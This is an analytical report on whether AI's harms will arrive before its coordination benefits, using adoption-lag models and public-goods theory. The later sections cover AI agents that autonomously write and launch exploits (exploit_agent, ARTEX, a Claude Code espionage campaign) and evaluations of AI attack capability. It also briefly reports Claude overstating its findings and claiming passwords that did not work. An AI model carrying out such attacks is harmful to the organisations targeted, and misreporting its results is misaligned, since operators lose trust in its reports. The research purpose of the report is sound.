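# Unilateral use of dangerous AI versus mutual adoption of coordinating AI

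## What is being compared, and why does the order matter?

AI systems can help people attack one another, but they can also help people reach agreements and check that the other side keeps them. Specialists in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, want to know which kind of help will arrive first. One way to answer is to ask which capability AI will gain first. Another is to look at how each is adopted once it exists. An attacker can use a new tool alone, while a tool for keeping an agreement does very little until the other side accepts it.

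This comparison uses four terms. A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to give substantial help with mass harm, mainly through cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Coordinating AI is AI that helps parties reach, monitor or keep agreements, for instance by searching for terms both sides could accept or by going through one side's records to check that side's compliance. For either kind of AI, the capability date is the date when a system can first do the task well enough for the intended use. The adoption lag is the time from that date to the first effective use in the real world.

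The qualification "well enough for the use in question" matters because attacks and audits require different levels of reliability. An intruder whose software fails on most targets can move on to others, but a government using software to check whether a rival is cheating can less easily tolerate a wrong answer. A single general-purpose model could therefore be good enough for an attack well before it is good enough for an audit.

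### An intruder and an auditor

Suppose that a company releases a model this afternoon that is better than its predecessors at writing exploits, the code used to break into systems through software flaws. An intruder who already runs automated tools can connect them to the new model tonight without anyone else's agreement. Google's threat analysts found roughly this kind of set-up in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), an exposed server held a piece of software, exploit_agent, connected to several language models, including leading commercial models and others running locally. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after their makers announced a fix, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, all without human involvement. A comment in the configuration file described the operation as a pilot.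 The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which is far from mass harm, but the case shows how little permission such an operation needs.

Now suppose two governments have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, the computations that produce new models. Each wants to know that the other's companies respect the limit, and neither wants to hand over trade secrets. An AI auditor might help. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, an organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, describes how one could work. The two parties hire the auditor together and specify the questions it has to answer. It reviews all of one side's data, requests anything that looks important and missing, and writes a report with its conclusions and an assessment of whether its access was good enough to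 support them. Both parties get the report, and the auditor's servers then delete the data.

Even after an AI system can audit compliance with a treaty, governments must make many decisions before they use it. Each government must be convinced that the other has not tampered with the system, approve it for use on sensitive records, find the legal authority to give it access to companies' data centres, and agree in advance to treat unwelcome findings as valid.

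The auditor example remains hypothetical. On 20 November 2026 President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models before release, and said that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Neither of these more definite plans sets a limit that an auditor could check.

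### The argument in steps

The case for expecting the harms first runs like this:

1. Harm needs one willing user. Someone with access to a dangerous capability can use it without anyone else's agreement.
2. Coordination needs several consenting institutions. An AI system that verifies or mediates an agreement works only once each party accepts it, and often the agencies and legislatures behind each party as well.
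3. Institutions are slow to adopt new tools, and much slower than attackers.
4. So the harms may come first, even if both capabilities arrive together.

Let D be the date AI becomes capable of the dangerous use, and a the lag before that use is adopted. Let C and c be the same quantities for the coordinating use. The harm arrives at D + a and the benefit at C + c. If the two capabilities arrive together, the use with the shorter lag comes first. Otherwise, the benefit comes first only if the coordinating capability arrives more than c − a before the dangerous one. As a hypothetical example, if attackers need one month and a treaty tool needs two years, the treaty tool has to be ready more than 23 months before the dangerous capability.

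Cyberattacks give the first premise decent support. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had turned ARTEX, an open-source AI framework for security testing, on real organisations. *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the FBI notice, which describes ARTEX as enabling "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. Attackers also don't need the model maker's consent. Some run models on their own machines, and in 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several cases in which intruders broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' AI allowances.

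Attackers who are willing to use dangerous AI still face a lag before they can use it effectively, and the lag differs from one capability to another. Help Net Security also reports that Google found the attack frameworks can exploit simple vulnerabilities but leave traces that make them easier to catch. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. The lag is presumably longer for biological and chemical weapons, because the user also needs materials, equipment and some skill with them.

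The second premise applies well to the treaty auditor but poorly to some other tools. A ministry can use an AI forecaster, or rehearse its negotiating position with an AI system, without anyone else's consent. Some groups that do need mutual consent can get it quickly. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could serve price-fixing, crime rings and even coup plots. Conspirators are few, want the same thing, and don't have to go through official procurement. The second premise therefore depends on the number and kind of parties, and it is strongest for rival states. The number of parties affects both sides of the comparison, since the chance that somebody attacks grows with the number of people who can, and the wait for an agreement tends to grow with the number of signatures it needs.

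The third premise rests mostly on governments' record with AI in general. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argued that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector. Private job listings were four times more likely than public ones to be AI-related, and the Department of Defense alone accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. She attributed the gap to mundane causes: too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, old computer systems with high security needs, heavy legal requirements, and officials who risk a lot and gain little by trying something new. She also pointed out that if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays a fixed number of months behind will fall further behind in capability.

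This premise may not hold. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) updates the 2025 evidence, finding that adoption had sped up in recent years, although bottlenecks remained and a handful of large agencies still accounted for much of the use. Vaintrob herself took seriously the possibility that agencies would rush to adopt AI after a crisis and cut corners on security and testing. A lag that lasts years in calm times could shrink to weeks in an emergency, but adoption would be less safe. Most of this evidence also concerns one government buying software for its own work. Forethought's researchers say diplomacy will "probably" take up coordinating tools more slowly than business will, but they offer no measurement.

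### Why a few months can matter

The order matters because a delay can reduce the benefits of coordinating AI as well as postpone them. Some uses lose much of their value once the thing they guard against has happened. For example, a limit on training runs is most useful before anyone has trained a model that breaks it. After that, someone may have copied the model, and the agreement has to govern how people use it, which is harder to monitor.

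In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) build a research agenda on this point, focusing on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They argue that when AI is improving quickly, small differences in time can mean large differences in capability, so a small push can put a risk-reducing capability ahead of the risk it addresses. In one of their examples, safety techniques might keep up if AI safety research is automated early enough relative to research into making AI more powerful.

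They sort the promising tools into three classes. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, help people see what is coming and judge it well. Coordination-enabling tools include automated negotiation, treaty verification (gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping its promises), and monitoring that reveals dangerous activity without exposing everything else. The term "coordinating AI" refers to this second class. Risk-targeted tools address a specific threat, for example by improving information security or by screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from building a pandemic virus.

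How much faster can anyone make these tools arrive? Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that a push could bring a key application forward by decades. For applications with an obvious market they think the room may be only weeks or months, since companies are already hurrying. For those with weaker commercial incentives it could be many months or even years. They list four ways to do it:

- curate the data a tool needs for training, and build tests that measure its performance;
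- write the surrounding software, or scaffolding, that lets an existing model do a specialised task;
- persuade companies and governments to devote computing power to the application;
- remove barriers that have nothing to do with the AI itself.

The first three mainly bring the capability date forward. The fourth includes all the remedies for barriers to adoption, which shorten the lag. Developers can improve the interface or make an existing tool more accessible. They can increase demand by building a trusted brand and ensuring that key institutions are ready to adopt the tool quickly. They can also supply technology that cautious users will insist on, such as strong privacy protection.

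This division matters for the argument in steps because bringing the capability date forward by six months may well put the coordinating capability before the dangerous one, but it puts the coordinating *use* first only if the adoption lag is short enough. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt partly acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that the order of capabilities is not all that matters, because people also need time to build the systems that depend on them. For the treaty auditor, those systems would include inspection rights and an agreed procedure for disputes, which software developers can't supply.

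### Building a tool alone and using it alone

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also claim that people can often accelerate beneficial tools unilaterally, whereas delaying harmful ones may need consensus. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that technological progress is "more unilateralist than consensus-based", because a breakthrough needs only one developer, and if one holds back, another may step in. That makes dangerous capabilities hard to stop, but it also lets someone who wants a helpful tool build it without needing others to agree, usually with more goodwill than a campaign to slow things down would attract.

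They concede that such a head start may not last, since the market may catch up within a year or two or a new generation of models may make the work obsolete. But they argue that even a brief lead can be worth having if it comes at a crucial moment.

This seems right about building the tools. A small team could write a prototype of the treaty auditor without asking any government. Forethought suggests starting by working with a law or financial auditing firm to automate parts of its job, or by testing whether an auditor can detect that someone has put it in a counterfeit environment. But however much work the team did, the finished auditor could only do its job once two governments agreed to give it access and acted on what it found.

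For some tools the difference hardly matters. Anyone who builds a better forecaster can use it the same day. The difference matters more for arbitration software, which would settle disputes under a contract. Forethought's researchers expect people to want a lot of confidence in its impartiality before they bind themselves to its decisions, and the courts would have to recognise the results. Removing barriers to adoption is also less unilateral than the other three kinds of work. An outsider can build a trusted brand, but can't prepare a foreign ministry to adopt a tool quickly unless the ministry wants to prepare.

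Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest, in another footnote, that building tools may be more promising than policy work if AI progress outpaces governments' ability to respond. But a government too slow to pass a law in time may also be too slow to adopt the tool, so the suggestion is strongest for tools that work without governments and weakest for treaty verification.

### Three explanations of what comes first

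Adoption lag may be one reason AI's harms might arrive before its benefits for coordination. If so, two governments that wanted to limit training and already had a working auditor would still need months or years of approvals, purchases and legislation before using it. The useful preparation would then be institutional, and people could do much of it before the technology was ready.

A second explanation may be that coordinating AI is harder to make than dangerous AI, so even governments willing to adopt it quickly would find nothing good enough. Forethought describes confidential monitoring as "technologically difficult", because the really useful versions may need very high reliability, and judges that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation does not yet exist.

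The third is political will. The leaders may not want the agreement, in which case a perfect tool and a fast approval process would change little. The US-China talks give this reading some support. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel when they met in September 2026, but The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. By November he was announcing joint guardrails. Bessent said that month that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

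The three obstacles can operate together, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which one caused a delay. Separating their effects requires cases in which two of the three were already absent.

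## Why can one attacker be enough when an agreement needs every party?

The case for expecting harm first starts with the claim that an attack needs only one willing user, while an agreement needs consent from several institutions. Economists have studied both situations as part of the theory of public goods, which are goods such as clean air that benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. Their models give a rough estimate of the gap between the two cases and show which assumptions it depends on.

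### How individual efforts combine

With many public goods, people's contributions simply add up. If a hundred households each pay $10 into a flood-relief fund, the fund holds $1,000, and one household's refusal costs it $10. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to a paper he had published in 1983, wrote out the formula for an extreme alternative, in which the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody. Let x₁ to xₙ be the contributions of n people, and X the amount of the good that all of them enjoy. The 1983 paper compared three rules:

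- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a circular island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of the dike around it. In the retelling by Kovenock and Roberson, two economists who model attacks on networks, the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected against a flood. A best-shot good is more like several laboratories searching for a vaccine, where everyone benefits from the best result and the other attempts add nothing.

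The economist Scott Barrett applied the scheme to states in *Why cooperate?*, sorting global public goods into "single best efforts", "weakest links" and "aggregate efforts". Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives an example of each. One capable country could protect everyone from an asteroid by building a missile system to deflect it. Ending polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change requires most of the large emitters, but Monaco can stay out without much effect.

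Preventing AI attacks and adopting a coordinating AI both follow the weakest-link formula, in which the lowest contribution determines the result. If each potential attacker contributes 1 by holding back and 0 by attacking, everybody is safe only if the minimum is 1. This is a weakest-link structure, in which the least careful or least protected actor determines the outcome for all. If each government contributes 1 by adopting a treaty tool and 0 by refusing it, the tool also works only if the minimum is 1. This is a unanimity structure, in which the benefit arrives only when every required party takes part. But a treaty has a list of parties, whereas safety depends on everyone who could attack, most of whom diplomats cannot identify.

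Requiring unanimity may be less hopeless than it sounds. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three kinds of game and found the least free riding (leaving others to bear the cost) under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. That makes sense, since a player whose refusal destroys the whole benefit can't gain from what others contribute.

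Governments deciding on a treaty know less about each other than that reasoning requires. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link goods where each participant knows only its own costs. They found several equilibria, meaning outcomes where no participant can do better by changing only its own choice, and even the best of them was inefficient. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, identified circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that they would collectively prefer to avoid.

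### When nobody means any harm

One actor can be enough to cause harm even when everyone has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes N people who care only about the common good and can each take some initiative alone. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, V\*. Each person estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

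If V\* is negative, a given person goes ahead by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), where F(d) is the chance that the error is no larger than d. The chance that at least one person does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V\* = −1, so the initiative is clearly bad. Each person then wrongly judges it worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Nobody is biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

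In one historical case, the Australian grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. In another, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments had known until the late 1970s. They believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a researcher who publishes a dangerous method in good faith. That researcher isn't the attacker, but may increase the number of people who could carry out an attack.

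Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one member of a group can block something, "with merely the sign reversed". One of their examples is a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it. Another is a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

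Reversing the sign in the example gives a treaty with a true value of +1. Five well-meaning governments each misjudge it as harmful 16% of the time, so all five approve it only about 42% of the time.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone do so less often. They can pool their information, defer to a vote, or demand a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for that estimate rises from zero when only one person can act to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. By symmetry, when either of two governments can veto a treaty, each should give it some benefit of the doubt and approve it unless its own estimate is below about −0.54.

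Critics mostly accept the mathematics but question how often it matters. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) argued that existing institutions already reduce much of the problem, because international negotiations force the parties to share their estimates. He expected the curse to be worst with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he thought future AI would combine all three. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that dissenters have often been right, and that with weapons technology "unilateral action by altruists is at most a minor factor". This last point seems fair, and it means that the curse explains some leaks and releases, while most of the danger comes from people who intend harm.

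### The odds with many actors

If n independent actors each have a chance p of causing harm over some period, whatever their intentions, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If n parties each adopt an agreement independently with probability q, the chance that all of them adopt it is qⁿ.

If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If five parties each have an independent 80% chance of joining an agreement, the chance that all of them join is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured either kind of probability for AI.

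Each actor is very unlikely to attack and each government is very likely to agree, yet the attack is about twice as likely as the agreement. To make the agreement more likely than the attack by changing just one of these probabilities, each actor's chance of attacking (p) would have to fall below about 2%, or each government's chance of agreeing (q) would have to rise above about 91%. Kovenock and Roberson quote the line "we only have to be lucky once" from a statement the IRA addressed to Margaret Thatcher after failing to kill her.

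### How long the first and the last take

The more useful model describes how long each actor waits before acting. In the simplest version, every actor's lag is exponential with mean m, so the chance of acting in the next month is the same however long the actor has already waited.

The chance that one actor has not acted by time t is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time to act. The chance that none of n independent actors has acted by then is e^(−nt/m). This is the same formula with m/n in place of m, so the first of them acts after m/n on average.

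The last takes longer. Once the first has arrived, n − 1 remain, and because past waiting makes no difference, the next one takes m/(n − 1) on average, then m/(n − 2), and so on. The average wait for all n is

m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

Suppose there are 20 potential attackers, each with a mean lag of 10 years. On average, the first attack comes after 10/20 years, or six months. If two governments each have a mean lag of 2 years, it takes an average of 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3 years for both to finish. The first attack therefore comes in one-sixth of the time the agreement takes, even though a typical attacker takes five times as long as a typical government.

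The agreement still comes first about 7% of the time. Attackers arrive at a combined rate of two a year, and each of the two governments finishes at a rate of one half per year. The chance that one government finishes before any attacker arrives is 1/3, and the chance that the other then does too is 1/5, for a combined chance of 1/15. For the coordinating use to come first on average, the coordinating capability would need a head start of more than two and a half years.

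The formula changes a little when the governments differ in speed. If their average lags are 1 year and 4 years, both finish after about 4.2 years on average. Halving the faster government's lag saves less than two months, while halving the slower one's saves almost two years. A state that wants a treaty tool in use quickly may therefore do better to work on a slower counterparty's approvals than on its own. Anomaly describes the same incentive in Barrett's weakest-link goods, where every country has a reason to help the ones that might fail.

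### What happens if the actors aren't independent

Real lags are correlated, which can greatly delay the first attack. After the capability date, many potential attackers may be waiting for the same event, such as the release of a freely downloadable model that matches one a company has kept under access controls. Suppose three years of the ten-year mean lag are a shared wait of this kind, and the other seven vary independently. With 20 attackers, the first attack then comes after 3 + 7/20 years on average, or about 3.4, slightly later than the two governments' agreement. If the whole lag were shared, 20 attackers would be no faster than one, and the first attack would take 10 years on average.

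If each party's average chance of acting stays the same, correlation between the parties makes an attack less likely and a complete agreement more likely. Suppose 20 potential attackers each have a 5% chance of attacking. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 64%. If a shared obstacle stops all of them half the time, and each has a 10% chance the other half, it falls to 44%. Similarly, if five governments each have an independent 80% chance of adopting, the chance that all five adopt is 33%. It rises to 54% if all five adopt when relations are good, each has a 60% chance of adopting when relations are bad, and the two conditions are equally common.

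Approval also takes longer if neither government wants to go first. If the second starts its approvals only after the first has finished, the average wait is 2 + 2 = 4 years. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games (2025)* explores a way around this, in which each player commits in advance to a rule for responding to the others. In weakest-link games, the standout rule is to match the lowest contribution among the other players. A government using this rule never commits more than its least committed counterparty, so it has no reason to wait for the other to go first. That could bring the average wait back down to three years. Each government's approvals would still take as long as before, because a self-executing contract can release money or data but can't make a legislature vote.

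### How many attackers there are, and whether they succeed

The 20 attackers must be people who are both able and willing to do harm, which excludes the many virologists who have no wish to and the many violent people who lack the skills. With four attackers instead of 20, the first attack takes 2.5 years on average, which is still sooner than the agreement. With three, it takes about 3.3 years, which is later than the agreement. With a single attacker, the chance of harm over the period is 5%.

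AI could increase the number of attackers. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Kyle Chan argues that small groups without expertise, or even individuals, may now have access to capabilities once confined to states and their militaries. With 200 attackers at the same mean lag, the first attack would come in under three weeks.

Some groups of attackers should count as one attacker. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the defence is only as strong as the weakest defender's effort, while the attack is as strong as the best attacker's effort. In equilibrium only one attacker is active, and sometimes those who most want to win leave the work to someone who cares less. This may describe the members of a single movement, but not extortionists, because each of them wants their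 own ransom.

An attack must also beat the defences. If one attempt in five succeeds, and attackers who fail keep trying at the same rate, each attacker's mean wait for a success rises from 10 years to 50. With 20 attackers, the mean wait for the first success rises from six months to 2.5 years. In the simpler model, where each has one chance, an attacker's probability of success, p, falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability of harm falls from 64% to about 18%.

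When there are few attackers and defences stop most of them, an agreement can come before the first successful attack. Four attackers with a mean lag of ten years and a one-in-five success rate would need 12.5 years on average. But ten years is far too long a lag for most cyberattacks, where measured delays are often days or weeks. A hundred attackers with a mean lag of one year and a one-in-ten success rate would first succeed after about five weeks on average. The model therefore supports the conclusion that harm comes first much more strongly for cyberattacks than for biological or chemical weapons, where fewer people have both the means and the will.

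### Agreements that don't need everyone

Many agreements take effect once enough parties have joined. The chance that at least k of n adopt is a sum of binomial probabilities, and the average wait for the kth party is m(1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)). With an 80% chance and a mean lag of 2 years for each government, the threshold makes a large difference:

| Parties that must adopt | Chance that they do | Average wait |
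|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 4.6 years |
| Any four of five | 74% | 2.6 years |
| Any three of five | 94% | 1.6 years |
| Two named great powers | 64% | 3.0 years |

An agreement that needs every party is less likely to succeed when there are many parties. The nuclear test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states to take effect, and even if each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would is about 10%.

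A good threshold can also attract the remaining states. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, but only after a quorum had signed. Barrett contrasted it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which bound just 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly considers this explanation plausible but incomplete, because substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals were fairly cheap and clean energy was not. The success of an AI agreement with a low threshold would probably also depend on how much states lose by complying. If they must give up a lead in a valuable technology, sanctions may not be enough to bring them in.

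For AI, the relevant threshold may be two governments. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in those two countries. Needing only two governments raises the chance of agreement from 33% to 64%, about the same as the chance of an attack in the original example. But it does not shorten the three-year wait, because the worked example already had only two governments. A low threshold helps more when any large enough group can make the agreement than when two particular rivals must both sign.

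### What one defector can spoil

A missing party can also leave much of the benefit intact. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, observes that cooperation between states is usually partial, with some loss of efficiency. Hirshleifer gave a formula for cases between the weakest link and the simple sum:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the contributions run from the smallest to the largest and the smallest gets the largest weight. Setting w₁ = 1 and the rest to 0 gives the weakest link, and equal weights give the sum.

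With five parties and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, half of the benefit survives if one party refuses. If each party is 80% likely to adopt, the expected benefit is about 59% of the maximum, compared with 33% under a strict weakest-link rule. Half of the benefit also arrives with the fourth party, after 2.6 years, whereas under the strict rule there is none until the fifth joins after 4.6 years. *Transnational Public Goods (2001)* calls such cases "weaker-link" goods and finds that countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements for them that leave everyone better off.

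The right formula depends on what the agreement does. An arrangement for sharing warnings about attackers helps whoever joins and improves as more do. Common safeguards on AI models come much closer to the strict minimum, where the weakest safeguards determine everyone's protection. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either the United States or China. If American companies' models refused to help with a biological weapon and one capable Chinese model didn't, or vice versa, those refusals would protect people mainly from attackers who hadn't tried the other model.

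## How quickly can attackers turn a new AI capability into harm?

The worked examples used invented attacker lags of one year or ten years. Real lags depend heavily on the kind of attack. Security firms have timed cyberattacks since 2018, although the delay they measure isn't quite the adoption lag. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is a single randomized trial and a few historical cases.

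### What time-to-exploit measures

Mandiant publishes an average called time-to-exploit. For each software flaw that attackers have used, its analysts count the days from the release of the maker's fix, or patch, to the first known attack. The number is negative if the attack came before the patch. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day if they first use it afterwards.

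| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The first three figures come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, and the 2023 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The last two come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, which covers Mandiant's annual report on the intrusions it investigated in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary of that report, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest average to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

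A negative mean alone can't establish that. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it. The mean is (9 × 3 − 100)/10, or about −7 days, even though nine of the ten first attacks came after the patch. Kutscher's reading has better support in Help Net Security's report that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed for 2023 were zero-days.

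The average also covers only flaws that somebody attacked. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts observed attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that victims often don't disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter, so the true figures may be lower still.

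More importantly, time-to-exploit is measured from the patch, whereas an adoption lag is measured from when an AI system becomes good enough to help. Skilled, well-organised attackers would have a short time-to-exploit even without AI, so a fall in it is evidence about AI only if AI caused the fall.

### How much of the fall AI explains

AI probably caused little of the fall in the average time to exploit a vulnerability, at least up to 2025. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025. It had already fallen by 31 days by 2021–22, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by 58 days by 2023, when AI models were still poor at carrying out attacks.

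Some of the fall came from a change in which flaws attackers used. If a share z of the flaws are zero-days, used on average Z days before the patch, and the rest are n-days, used on average N days after it, then

mean time-to-exploit = (1 − z)N − zZ.

CPO Magazine reports that zero-days usually made up 61–62% of exploited flaws in earlier years, against 70% in 2023. That shift alone would lower the average time to exploit. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days 10 days before a patch on average (Z = 10) and other flaws 100 days after one (N = 100). These values are invented, but they roughly reproduce the 2021–22 average. Raising the zero-day share z from 62% to 70% then cuts the mean from 32 days to 23, even if no attacker gets faster. That would account for about a third of the drop to 5 days, and the rest would have to come from attackers exploiting flaws earlier.

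This explanation works less well after 2023. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and described the trend as stabilization. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws of all kinds in 2025, so zero-days again made up roughly 70%, if the two counts are comparable. The further fall to −7 days therefore seems to come from attackers using zero-days for longer before a patch, attackers using n-days sooner after one, or a few extreme cases.

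Mandiant's investigators didn't think AI had caused that. They found attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software faster, but Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches "were the direct result of AI". Criminals were also getting faster by organising better. When one group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the two groups now prepare the hand-off in advance.

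Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, more than in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11. Subtracting these from the totals suggests that n-days, which are flaws exploited after disclosure, rose from about 3 a month to nearly 7. AI has the least material to analyze when exploiting n-days, but Google's researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI more efficient for this work. The number of newly disclosed flaws also doubled between January and August, which gave attackers more to choose from whether or not they used AI.

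### From a new tool to the first attack

Cases where both the tool's release and the first attack have dates give a better estimate of the adoption lag. One example is ARTEX, the open-source framework in the FBI's November warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* dates its release to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. The FBI dates the first known attacks to August at the latest, so attackers needed at most two months, and perhaps only days.

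ARTEX connects to AI models that companies already offer and contains none of its own. In the attackers' set-ups that analysts examined, cheap Chinese models were the most common. The models must have been good enough some time before July, but attackers lacked the surrounding software. One developer wrote it, by his own account for authorised security testing, and it then became available to anyone. He removed the original in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate. By early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may not belong to criminals.

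The results were serious crimes but fell far short of mass harm. Attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that another campaign, against a cloud backup service, gained access to more than 2,250 customers, but the FBI text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the tool to the outages that hit American banks, airports and email services the same week as the warning.

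Attackers can also quickly exploit flaws that defenders' own AI finds. The Hacktron AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups had joined within a week. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a similar case from late August. Security researchers used AI to build a working attack on newly disclosed flaws in a printer-management system within a day, and by the fourth day an attacker, probably also using AI, was attacking hundreds of organisations.

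A state-backed campaign took longer to appear. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude Code had been on general release since May 2025 and Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, which suggests a lag of about four months or less.

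That estimate relies on Anthropic's account of its own product, and Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check. The company also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to verify its results. Mandiant's judgment about 2025 can still be right, since one campaign against 30 targets is a small part of a year's intrusions.

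### What simulated attacks add

The measured lag between a new AI capability and its use in an attack includes some of the time defenders take to notice the attack, so the true lag may be shorter. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage.

Laboratory tests can show when AI models gain a capability, even if no attacker has used it yet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built an imitation company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by the institute's researchers, compares seven models given the same computing budget. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In April 2026, the institute reported that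 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

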